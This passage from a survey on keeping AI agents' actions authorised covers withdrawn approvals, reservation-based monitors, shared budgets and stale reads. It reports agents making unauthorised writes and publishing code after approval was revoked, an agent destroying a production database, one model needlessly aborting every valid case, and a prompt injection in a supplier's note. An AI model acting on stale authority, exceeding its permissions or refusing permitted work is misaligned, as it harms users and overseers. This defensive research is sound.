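The rule also prevents some needless refusals. If two managers have each approved a change and the first withdraws approval, the second manager's approval is still enough. A monitor that recorded only the first approval would block the change.

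CommitGate is a monitor that applies the rule. It collects the signed facts directly from their owners, since an agent could have altered anything it passed on, and looks for a complete justification. This check is provisional, so the service that makes the change has to check again in the same indivisible step as the write.

Like a predicate check, the rule protects only against changes in facts that somebody listed, and some harms are hard to express as facts about a single action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent, and it later asks to send the auditor a report. The request looks harmless by itself, and a person could approve that exact file and recipient. The paper therefore proposes that the dialog show the combined effect of the agent's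 steps and compare it with the user's original instructions.

### Reservations between two services

If an approval service and a ticket service have separate databases, neither can check both records and write in one step. Even if the approval service is queried just before the write, the approval could change between the query and the write.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a temporary permission for one exact change to one version of the ticket. Once CommitGate has found a complete justification, the approval service checks it and issues the reservation with an expiry time and a number that the ticket service will accept only once. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks it as used and changes the ticket, all in one step.

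If a reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the ticket service can use it no later than

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued it. With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to a millisecond, this is 1.002 seconds.

A reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at time 10 that was good until time 12. The owner withdrew the approval at time 11, and the ticket service would still accept the reservation at time 12 but not at 13. At most one change can go through after a withdrawal, because each reservation works only once. A company that can't accept even one such change would need reservations it can cancel, or two services that coordinate every write.

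Santos-Grueiro compared five arrangements in 300 runs. The approval changed while the ticket, the planned edit and the ticket's version stayed the same. Each combination had the same outcome in all 15 of its runs.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the monitor's check | Approval withdrawn between the check and the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ticket changed | Ticket changed |
| Version check on the ticket | Ticket changed | Ticket changed |
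| Recheck by the agent's software | Refused | Ticket changed |
| Recheck of both services at a later stage | Refused | Ticket changed |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

All five arrangements allowed the edit when the agent had a valid approval, including when a second approval had replaced a withdrawn one. In the last row, the manager always withdrew the approval before the approval service issued the reservation, so these runs don't cover the remaining risk that an approval is withdrawn while the reservation is still valid.

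### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees for a mathematical model of the system in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The proofs establish that:

- CommitGate selects a whole justification, never parts of several.
- Every change in a run has a valid justification at the moment of the write, even if other programs withdraw approvals or change versions between steps.
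- The ticket service can use a reservation only once, and only for the change it names.

If the policy requires a premise, every accepted justification is also guaranteed to contain an approval that is in force and was given for the current version, which rules out pooling. This guarantee assumes that the services issuing facts are honest and never reuse an identifier. If a service gave approvals 3 and 4 the same identifier, the pooled permission would pass.

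The proofs also assume that every write goes through the checking service, that the check and the write happen as a single step, that nobody can forge a signature, and that clocks stay within the stated limit. They don't cover crashes, policy changes, or whether the Python programs match the model. The two-service prototypes don't meet one assumption. In the 300 runs, the premise contained the version the agent had seen, but the guarantee against pooling requires the version from the approval record. The two versions were the same in every run because Santos-Grueiro had set them up that way.

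### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

An agent might make some of this unnecessary by checking again before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. After the agent began preparing the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered another required fact.

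In some runs the agent got no signal. In others it received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change when nothing stopped it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
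| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests under its rules on cybersecurity, which also catch some harmless work.

With no signal, the agents often had no way to find out what had happened. But in 14 of the 36 cases, they could have found the change with the tools they already had for reading records. The four models with complete results still each made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes in those 14 cases.

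The status tool helped mainly when the model used it. GPT called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices were more reliable, though 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the final write together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. A notice gives the model the new fact itself, unlike the general warning that failed to help a browser agent.

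Telling a model that a fact is out of date doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In a simpler experiment, each model had to commit or abort, and it received a flag if a required fact was no longer valid. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 flagged cases. The other models seldom did, but they also aborted many cases where nothing was wrong. GPT aborted all 54 of these, often on the grounds that another check was needed, which the experiment didn't allow.

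Ordinary tests of agents may not reveal the problem. τ-bench simulates customer service and scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the account's owner withdrew just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 of their runs, and τ-bench's scorer gave full marks every time.

### Publishing code after a revocation

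Santos-Grueiro used OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, to have the five models fix two old bugs in the Python library Requests. The models then had to test the code and publish it to "production", the version real users would get. After each agent read a valid approval, the owner withdrew the approval without telling the agent.

When the release service checked only the code's version, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 of their runs. All the code passed its tests. When the service checked the approval in the same step as publication, it refused all 12 attempts. In 11 runs, the agent then published to "staging", a trial environment for which it had a separate approval and which the instructions had named as the fallback. In the other run, it stopped.

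Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs across all conditions, mostly because they did not reach the publishing step. Their results therefore give little evidence about how they respond to a refusal.

### Approvals that arrive while the agent waits

The agent may have no chance to check again after its action is approved. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. When the approval arrives, LangChain matches it to the waiting call by its position in the list and runs the call. It doesn't reread the approval or the record the call will change, and the model gets no turn before the call runs.

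Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during this pause. LangChain then carried out all 28 waiting writes without valid authority. In matching runs with the new check, it carried out none. The four larger models then reread the record before trying again, and made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another test, all five models asked for two edits to a ticket in one message, and the reviewer approved both at version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain always made the second edit, while the new check always refused it. But a reviewer who saw both edits together may well have meant to approve both. A policy that ties approvals to the version can't allow both unless it treats them as one action.

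Tying an approval to the whole ticket also blocks writes because of changes that don't matter. When somebody altered a field that the agent had not read, the check refused four of Qwen's writes and three by each of the other models. In a separate test with three services, the check allowed all nine harmless cases when the premises were limited to the relevant facts, but refused all nine when the premise was a counter that went up with any change in the service.

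### What the check costs

CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval check, compared with a simpler program that made the same reservations. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to choose an action. A company that doesn't already use reservations would also have to add the time taken by the extra steps between services, which the comparison leaves out.

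Competition for the same record matters more. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at once, the first succeeded and the other 15 failed because their reservations were for the old version. Making the reservations last longer did not change this result, and it meant a withdrawn approval could still take effect for longer.

A reservation can also expire too soon. When one client program handled all 16 workers, it typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it, so almost none of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit. Running each worker separately cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes to different tickets then finished in time. An agent should therefore finish its other preparation before requesting a reservation.

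### Trust in a project that keeps changing

Some approvals are meant to last. A coding agent reads settings from its project folder, and some of them make it start other programs. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the agent therefore asks whether to trust it. The user judges the project as it is that day, but months later the agent may run whatever the project contains by then.

The security company Mindgard examined this in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. According to its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the trust remained in all three after a later contribution changed the settings, so the agent could start a different program without asking. Mindgard reported this in February 2026, and all three vendors replied that it was not a vulnerability.

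Mindgard argues that the dialog doesn't tell users they are accepting every future change, including changes by people who haven't joined the project yet. Other contributors review changes, but they can easily miss one altered word among forty files, especially if they don't know that it determines which program starts. Cursor once tied its approval of an outside tool to the tool's name, so a new command under that name kept the old approval. Cursor fixed this within 13 days of the report. Microsoft's editor VS Code also prompts users for approval again when such a tool's settings change.

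The vendors answer that trusting a project means trusting its contents even as they change, and that teams should catch bad changes in code review. OpenAI's reviewer also warned of approval fatigue, where people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and noted that several tools might each ask about the same change. Anthropic's security documentation also lists measures against prompt fatigue, and makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

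Whether repeated prompts would tire users depends on how often the agent asks. Mindgard expects no prompts in an ordinary week, because the relevant settings rarely change, but gives no measurements. Ordinary source code may change many times a day, and if the agent asked about every edit, users would soon approve the prompts without reading them. This is a reason to ask again only about files that can start programs or widen the agent's permissions. Code review remains useful, but the agent can't learn from it whether the user has seen the new settings.

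Mindgard proposes that when the user grants trust, the agent store a fingerprint of those files and any files they refer to. If the fingerprint differs the next time the agent starts, the agent would show what changed and who changed it, then ask the user again. This is a version check, so a harmless edit to a comment would also trigger it.

Codex now does this for hooks, which are commands that run at set points in the agent's work. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, it stores a fingerprint of each hook the user trusts and skips a new or changed hook until the user reviews it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that the fingerprint covers the hook's definition but not the contents of the scripts it refers to. A rewritten script can therefore keep its approval, as in the OpenClaw advisory. Fingerprinting the scripts too would prevent this, but the agent would probably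 have to ask for approval more often.

Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, lets users trust a folder permanently or for a single run. Trusting it for one run leaves much less time for its contents to change, but the user has to decide again each time Vibe starts and gets no help spotting what has changed.

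## Shared budgets: several agents allowed on the same old figure

A permission can go out of date even if nobody withdraws it or edits what it covers. When several agents spend from one budget, each permitted payment changes the figure that the other agents' permissions depend on.

Peng and Wu (2026) give an example in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. Alice and Bob are on the same team, which may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and another asks to transfer 1 credit from Bob's.

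1. The monitor reads that the team has spent 9 credits and allows Alice's transfer, which would bring the total to 10.
2. The monitor reads the total again. It is still 9, because Alice's transfer hasn't gone through yet, so the monitor allows Bob's transfer too.
3. Alice's transfer goes through, and the total rises to 10.
4. Bob's transfer goes through, and the total rises to 11.

As with write skew, the two transfers conflict because of what each check read. One transfer changes Alice's balance and the other changes Bob's, so a system that compares only these changes finds no conflict and makes neither transfer wait.

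A common way of connecting a policy engine (a program that checks requests against written rules) makes this fault likely. The application looks up the team's total and sends it with the request, so the engine receives the number 9 but has no control over the record it came from.

Human approval can stretch the gap from milliseconds to hours. Suppose Alice's transfer goes to a manager for approval while the total is 9, and Bob's transfer goes through in the meantime. If the monitor accepts the manager's approval, the total reaches 11. If it checks the budget again, it has to refuse a transfer that the manager has approved. This protects the budget but wastes the manager's work, and somebody may have to sort out the refused transfer by hand.

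### An order that justifies every decision

Peng and Wu use "policy state" to mean the facts the rules depend on, such as spending so far, remaining stock and approvals. Their condition, policy-state serializability, requires decisions and effects that could have come from handling the requests one at a time, with each decision following from the policy state immediately before it.

Let rᵢ be the i-th request in such an order and Sᵢ the policy state just before it. If Q picks out the facts that the policy P needs, the decision must be

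dᵢ = P(rᵢ, Q(Sᵢ, rᵢ)).

If E is the effect of the action, the next policy state must be

Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Sᵢ, rᵢ) if the decision is "allow",

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if the decision is "deny".

The order must also produce the same effects and the same final policy state as the real run. An operation that finished before another began must come before it in the order, as in strict serializability. The rest of the company's data doesn't have to fit the order.

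In the example, whichever transfer comes first is checked against a total of 9 and raises it to 10. The other must then be checked against 10, and the policy denies it. Neither order allows both transfers, so the run that ended at 11 breaks the condition.

A request that is waiting for a person has no place in the order until the monitor finally allows or denies it. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee that an approved request will go through.

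### What the monitor has to know

Peng and Wu built a monitor called MasuGate to enforce this condition. It relies on "contracts", in which the systems that store the facts and carry out the actions declare which facts each request involves. The contracts give each piece of policy state a name, or scope, such as "team-budget:research" for the research team's budget.

For operation i, let C(i) be the facts that the policy check reads, R(i) the facts that the action reads, and W(i) the facts that the action changes. One operation can invalidate another's check if

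W(i) ∩ C(j) ≠ ∅.

To catch every such conflict, the contracts must satisfy

C(i) ∪ R(i) ∪ W(i) ⊆ scopes(i).

Peng and Wu prove that policy-state serializability follows if the contracts meet this requirement and the monitor keeps operations with a common scope from interfering with each other. The proof orders operations by when each one takes effect or is refused. Any action that could change a fact behind the decision on operation i shares a scope with i, so the monitor makes one of them wait, detects the change in a recheck, or has already set aside what i needs.

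An unnecessary scope only causes some extra waiting, but a missing one removes the guarantee. MasuGate also lets policies read and compare registered facts but not run arbitrary code, so that it can work out in advance which facts a decision depends on. It depends on complete mediation, so an administrator's script that writes directly to the spending records can bring back the original fault.

### Locks, transactions and reservations

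The simplest fix is a single lock that covers every check and the action that follows it. This gives correct decisions, but the sales team has to wait for the research team's transfers. If the monitor holds the lock while a manager considers a request, the other teams have to wait for the manager.

A programmer can instead write one serializable transaction that checks the budget and makes the transfer. This is correct too, and transfers from separate budgets don't delay each other. But the rule is inside the code that moves the money, so changing a daily limit to a weekly one means editing that code.

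MasuGate keeps the rules in separate policy files and locks only the scopes a request needs. While it holds those locks, it evaluates the policy and makes the transfer in one database transaction. The agent receives the result and never holds a permission it could use later.

For slow approvals, MasuGate can recheck the policy after the manager answers, or it can hold the team's budget so that the team's other transfers wait. It can also reserve the amount. Unlike CommitGate's reservations, which permit one exact change to a record, these set aside part of a shared quantity. The monitor allows a new request only if

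spent + reserved + requested ≤ limit.

When Alice's transfer goes to the manager, the monitor reserves 1 credit. Bob's request would then need 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 credits, so the monitor denies it. If the manager rejects Alice's transfer, the credit becomes available again, but the monitor has already denied Bob's request unnecessarily. Reservations also work only for things that agents use up, such as money or stock. A rule about a customer's risk score would need a hold or a recheck instead.

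Peng and Wu tested these choices with one transfer that waited for approval, 16 transfers by other teams, and one competing transfer from the same budget.

| Arrangement | Other teams' transfers completed during the wait | Result for the approved transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One lock for everything, kept during the wait | 0 of 16 | Goes through |
| One lock for everything, released and followed by a recheck | 16 of 16 | Refused |
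| MasuGate with a recheck | 16 of 16 | Refused |
| MasuGate with a hold on the budget | 16 of 16 | Goes through |
| MasuGate with a reservation | 16 of 16 | Goes through |

With the hold, the competing transfer waited about a second before the monitor denied it, while with the reservation, the monitor denied it before the approval came.

The last two arrangements, reservations and holds, did less well with many approvals at once. In a larger test, 64 programs made transfers for up to 64 teams, and a tenth of the transfers needed approval. With 64 teams, MasuGate finished only 12.4% of unrelated transfers within the one-second approval time using reservations, and 7.5% using holds. Peng and Wu attribute this to queues in their prototype and its database.

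### Eighty transfers from a budget for fifty

In another test, 256 transfers drew on one budget that had room for 50. A monitor that only checked each request beforehand let through an average of 79.4 over five runs. The policy engine Cedar, which received the total along with each request, let through 80.8 because it applied the rule correctly to totals that were out of date. MasuGate, the single lock and the hand-written transaction each let through exactly 50.

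MasuGate's relative speed depended on how long each operation took. Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the protected work took almost no time, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers per second, about 13% fewer than the single lock. When each transfer included 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate completed 86.4 per second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. The hand-written transaction was about 7% faster than MasuGate in that case.

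Peng and Wu also made five changes to the rules, such as adding a limit for each agent. With MasuGate, these changes affected 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code. With the hand-written transaction, all 22 changed lines were in trusted code. Five small changes are weak evidence about programmers' working time, but they show which code reviewers would have to examine.

The last experiment simulated 256 purchases with limits on each user's daily costs, each team's budget and the stock of each item. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another product for controlling agents.

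| Monitor | Purchases completed | Of these, valid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded a user's daily cost limit, because its cost guard checks and charges the cost in one step. It had no such control over budgets and stock, which were in an outside database, and one team's budget and one item's stock ended up invalid in every run. These results apply to Peng and Wu's setup, which checked budgets and stock before changing the database. A company could connect the products more carefully. The purchases were scripted and involved no language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents would collide.

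### Permitted actions with outdated reasons

An agent can stay within every limit and still do something pointless because the facts behind its plan have changed. Suppose an agent plans to order more stock because the shelves are nearly empty, but another agent restocks them first. The planned order may still fit the budget.

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose a wider condition for such cases, covering the data the agent read, the evidence it retrieved, the policy and the agent's authority. In the strict version, every value the agent used in its reasoning must still be unchanged at the same moment, and the system must protect these values until the agent's change is safely stored. A weaker version allows the change even if some inputs have changed, as long as it passes a test against current facts. The test may establish that the order is still acceptable, but not that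 the agent would still have chosen it.

An issuer can revoke a supplier's certificate without changing the certificate's contents, so He and Yu also check whether it still applies. Their prototype prevented every fault they introduced in 28 test cases and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that pass work to each other through shared records. In one example, an agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th.

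Khan calls this "stale generation", because the fact goes stale while the model is generating its output. It occurs if agent i reads an item, agent j gives it a different value, and agent i then commits its own work:

read(i) < write(j) < write(i).

### Agents that read but write nothing

Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of three tasks and three runtimes (the software that runs the agents and handles their shared data). In the editing task, an editor and a reviewer worked on one document. In the planning task, one agent wrote a plan and another carried it out. In the support task, a reporter wrote a ticket, a triager set its priority and an engineer resolved it. The table shows how many sessions contained a stale read.

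| Runtime | Editing | Planning | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The editing figure without protection resulted from the design, which required both agents to read the document before either wrote to it. Both forms of protection reduced the figure to 0% by discarding the reviewer's change in every session, which kept the record consistent but lost the review.

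Khan's form of snapshot isolation was stricter than usual because it checked whether anything an agent had read had since changed, but it did so only when the agent had something to write. In the three failed support sessions, the triager read the ticket and handed over to the engineer without writing anything. The reporter then changed the ticket. Because the triager had written nothing, the runtime didn't check what it had read, and a judgement based on the old ticket could still reach the engineer.

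The fix is to check what every agent has read, even if the agent writes nothing. This matters for monitors because many of them work as the triager did. They read some records and send "approved" to another program, so the database registers only their reads.

A stale read doesn't always affect the outcome. Khan took cases from the sessions, gave the agent the newer value and checked whether its decision changed. It changed in all 43 of the reviewer's cases and in 18 of the engineer's 33. It changed in none of the editor's 100, because the editor wrote text that didn't depend on what it had read. A runtime that cancels work after every stale read would therefore cancel some of it needlessly.

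How often stale reads happen depends mainly on whether agents share data that they rewrite. Khan found none in 600 public records of agent sessions, but few of those agents shared data in this way. Of 100 sessions modelled on a common design with a shared workspace, 90 contained a stale read.

Agents can also rely on work that somebody later retracts. In 600 further sessions with three models, an executor acted on a planner's plan, and a supervisor then decided whether to retract the plan. Supervisors retracted 120 plans. Without protection, the executor's result remained in place every time. With a runtime that recorded who had relied on whose work and cancelled whatever depended on a retracted plan, none of these results remained.

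### Locking before the model call

With locks, an agent claims the data before it calls its model, so no other agent can make the result obsolete in the meantime. An agent that can't get the lock can also learn this before making the call. Khan recommends locking where a wasted call is worse than a missed contribution, although Khan's own runtime still called the model when an agent couldn't get the lock.

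Locking forces other agents to wait or give up. In the support task, locking raised the cost of a session by about 60% with GPT-4o and more than doubled it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation added no measurable cost in most cases and about 8% in one.

To see what happens when conflicts are common, Khan had up to 16 agents compete for the same data. The extra use of tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, closely followed

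extra tokens (%) ≈ 0.1 + 108 × abort rate.

An abort rate of 0.5 therefore increased token use by about 54%, or roughly one repeated model call per abort. Locking added almost no tokens in this test, but Khan estimates that it took several times as long with 16 agents.

Each conflict in that test wasted one model call. The loss is much greater if the agent has to repeat a whole task. For this reason, *Position* (2026), which argues that designers of multi-agent systems should prioritize concurrency control, calls for new methods that allow for slow and expensive model calls, for example by making the calls interruptible.

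In *ATCC*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine locking with optimistic control inside a database. They measured agents that searched for flights and booked seats. The agents' transactions averaged about 20 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for ordinary ones, and one abort could waste up to 100,300 tokens. The agents used most of their queries to explore and narrow down the options. The booking phase contained over 90% of the writes but touched only 3% of the rows.

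ATCC starts every transaction without locks. As the agent does more work and conflicts become more likely, a learned policy decides when to lock records that many transactions use. Before locking a record that the agent has already read, ATCC checks that the version hasn't changed. Other transactions can still read the last committed version while the agent holds the lock.

In the flight test, ATCC used about 13,000 tokens per transaction, while a purely optimistic method used 33,000. Agents using ATCC completed 2.5 times as many transactions as with the optimistic method and twice as many as with ordinary locking. The token savings were larger in a simulation with heavy competition, where ATCC used about 35,000 tokens and the optimistic method used more than 500,000. However, Zhou and colleagues ran that simulation with short random delays instead of a real model and estimated the tokens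 from the number of aborts.

ATCC also gives a transaction higher priority as its cost grows, and a high-priority transaction can force another to abort. This saves money, but it could delay an administrator trying to lower a budget. Changes that restrict what agents may do should probably take precedence regardless of cost.

### Telling the agent what changed

Some systems can't hold an agent's changes back until the end of a task. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Several services run a faulty version of their software. One agent has to repair them, while another has to create a trial copy of a service called geo. The copy will later receive a small share of real traffic.

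1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the faulty version, including geo.
2. The other agent reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one, and creates the trial copy from it.
3. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list.

The trial copy keeps the faulty version, and both agents report success. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. Giving each agent its own objects to change doesn't prevent this error, because the two agents never changed the same object.

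Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, tells an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether the change matters to its plan. Here the second agent would only need to correct the version in the trial copy. An agent can also ignore a change, such as a new line in a log file.

With notices alone, agents could keep revising their work forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Each writes 4, learns of the other's change, writes 2, and so on. CoAgent therefore assigns the agents an order when they start, and only the later agent has to respond to the earlier one's changes. The first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and both stop. If changes reach the system in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

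Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten tasks in which agents competed for the same data. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. Locking was just 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic control with full restarts was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens and came within 5% of the success rate of running the agents one at a time.

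CoAgent's guarantee assumes that agents judge the notices correctly. In the tests, an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, misjudged whether a notice was relevant in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding whether a log entry affects a plan, but it is far too high for enforcing a spending limit. The system that holds the budget therefore still has to check the limit itself when it makes the payment.

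## Infrastructure operations: which condition to check at the moment of writing

A spending limit is an easy condition to state, because the monitor only has to compare a total with a number. Agents that look after a company's computer systems also restart jobs, delete stored files and change people's access rights. For these actions it is harder to say which facts must still hold when the change takes effect. Harmful actions get through if the monitor checks too few facts, but the agent may get little done on a busy system if the monitor blocks an action whenever anything has changed.

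Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured both kinds of error on the same sixteen operations.

### Harmful and harmless changes to one record

The test set, ShiftGuard, has four operations from each of four areas: running jobs, processing data, storing files and managing access. In each trial, an agent has read a record and proposes a change to it, but the facts may differ from what the agent read. This can happen in five ways. For example, the agent may have read an old copy, or an earlier attempt may have succeeded although the reply was lost. Each way has a harmful version, which makes the proposed action unsafe, and a harmless version, which doesn't. Adding one undisturbed case gives eleven cases per operation.

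One of the operations is promoting a snapshot. A snapshot here is a saved copy of a dataset, and promoting it makes it the copy in use. The action u is safe in state s if four conditions hold together:

P(u, s) = ready(u, s) ∧ allowed(u, s) ∧ intact(s) ∧ ¬done(u, s).

An agent may promote a snapshot only if the snapshot has passed validation, policy allows the promotion, the data is intact, and nobody has already promoted it. The agent has read version 17 of the record, in which all four conditions hold. Zheng and colleagues compare three checks that can be made before the agent writes. The global check blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the record, the version check blocks it if this record has changed, and the predicate check blocks it if any of the four conditions no longer holds.

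| Change before the write | Global check | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter goes up, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Another program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

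Zheng and colleagues built all sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database. In the main test, a script always proposed the correct action, and another program made its change at the worst moment, between the check and the write. They ran each case 20 times, for a total of 3,520 trials per check. A separate program then used the event log and the final data to determine whether the write had been unsafe. The same team wrote this program for the same tasks, so both it and the check could miss a danger that the team overlooked.

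### How often each check blocks safe work

The percentages in the table are shares of all 3,520 trials, and the last column gives the median time in milliseconds.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Safe completions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 |
| Global check | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 0.13 |
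| Version check | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 |
| Predicate check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 |
| Transaction that locks the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 |

A separate check before the write helps mainly against accidental changes, as with Unix files. It was as bad as no check when the harmful change always landed between the check and the write. When other programs made their changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with this check ended in an unsafe write.

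The global check blocked all 1,600 trials with a harmless change. The version check blocked 80%, because the change altered the record itself in 1,280 of these trials and only monitoring data in the other 320. The team chose that mix of cases, so the 80% doesn't predict the rate in a real company. The predicate check blocked none, partly because "harmless" was defined to mean that the predicate still held. This result shows that the check works as designed when the stated conditions are the right ones.

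A trial counted as a safe completion if its final state was valid, even if another program had produced that state. The predicate check allowed all 1,920 writes that were safe to make, which is 54.5% of the total. The remaining 20 points of its safe-completion rate come from 700 trials with a harmful change, which still counted even though the check blocked the agent's write.

The serializable transaction reached the same results as the predicate check, but it had to restart every time the record changed. The locking transaction scored highest, at 89.8%, because it made the other program wait. If the wait exceeded a quarter of a second, the other program gave up and made its change after the agent had finished. The lock therefore mostly prevented the conflict in the test, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

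All the times are under a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a model call. The version check is faster than the predicate check partly because it blocks more writes, and a blocked write takes less time. In trials where both checks allowed the write, the median was 0.19 milliseconds for the version check and 0.25 milliseconds for the predicate check.

A second test had up to 16 programs changing records at random times while the agent "thought" for a fixed period. With 16 programs and 0.3 seconds of thinking, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when seven tenths were. At the higher share of harmless changes, 77.8% of attempts completed safely under the predicate check, 33.5% under the version check and 3.5% under the global check.

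Real agents think for much longer. With a single other program, about 8% of attempts met a change within 0.3 seconds. If changes keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one during the 6.5 seconds that Xu measured for a desktop agent is

1 − 0.92^(6.5 / 0.3) ≈ 84%.

This is only a rough guide, because the test programs deliberately picked recently created records. But it suggests that an agent with a version check would often have to start again even on a fairly quiet system.

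### A global check in everyday use

Terraform, a widely used program for setting up servers and networks, uses a global check. Its state file lists the resources it manages and has a serial number that rises whenever the contents change. A user can save a plan, have somebody review it and apply it later. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform applies the plan only if its serial number equals the current one. A change to one server therefore blocks a saved plan for another if the same state file lists both.

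The user who started the thread, kansberry, had two automated jobs that shared some settings. The first job changed nothing, yet Terraform rejected the second job's plan as stale. According to the reply, a run without changes shouldn't raise the serial number. Nobody in the thread established what went wrong.

The state file is also only a record of the real servers. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes letting Anthropic's Claude Code remove resources that appeared to be newly created. The agent had unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one. Terraform then destroyed the production system, including a database that, according to Fortune (2026), held years of course data. Grigorev had agreed to remove duplicates, but what the command deleted depended on the state file. A rule about the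 resources themselves, such as "delete nothing that serves live users", would have addressed the danger more directly than comparing serial numbers.

### Version numbers that the model fills in

A version check requires keeping track of which version the agent read. The model can include the version number in its proposal, much as a web client can send back a version tag with a request. Alternatively, the runtime can save the number when it delivers the record and attach it to the write.

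Zheng and colleagues compared using the model's number with using the runtime's number on 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Unsafe writes resulted from 4.9% of decisions that used the model's number and from none that used the runtime's.

A version number that is off by one can cause this failure. Suppose the record is at version 17 and the model writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18. The check compares 18 with 18 and allows the promotion. If the model had written 17, the check would have found a mismatch and blocked the promotion.

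Phi-4-mini, one of the three models, caused all of the unsafe writes behind the 4.9%. It gave a wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals and caused an unsafe write in 14.7% of its decisions. In a separate run, Llama-3.2-3B caused unsafe writes in 14.8% of decisions, and in 31.7% when the team collected its proposals again on different hardware. Larger models copied the number more reliably, but Qwen3.5-27B still reached 1.1%. The strongest commercial models would probably do better, but the repair requires so little that there is no good reason to rely on a model to copy the number correctly.

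The models' stated confidence was no use as a warning, since a model can't lower its confidence in response to a change it hasn't seen. Stated confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of proposals fell in the top tenth of the confidence scale.

### Conditions that are missing or wrong

Zheng and colleagues damaged the predicate check's conditions on purpose and counted how many of the 1,600 harmful changes then got through.

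| Fault in the conditions | Harmful changes let through |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Doesn't check that policy allows the action | 20% |
| Checks the policy in an outdated cache | 20% |
| Doesn't check that the record is in the right state | 16.2% |
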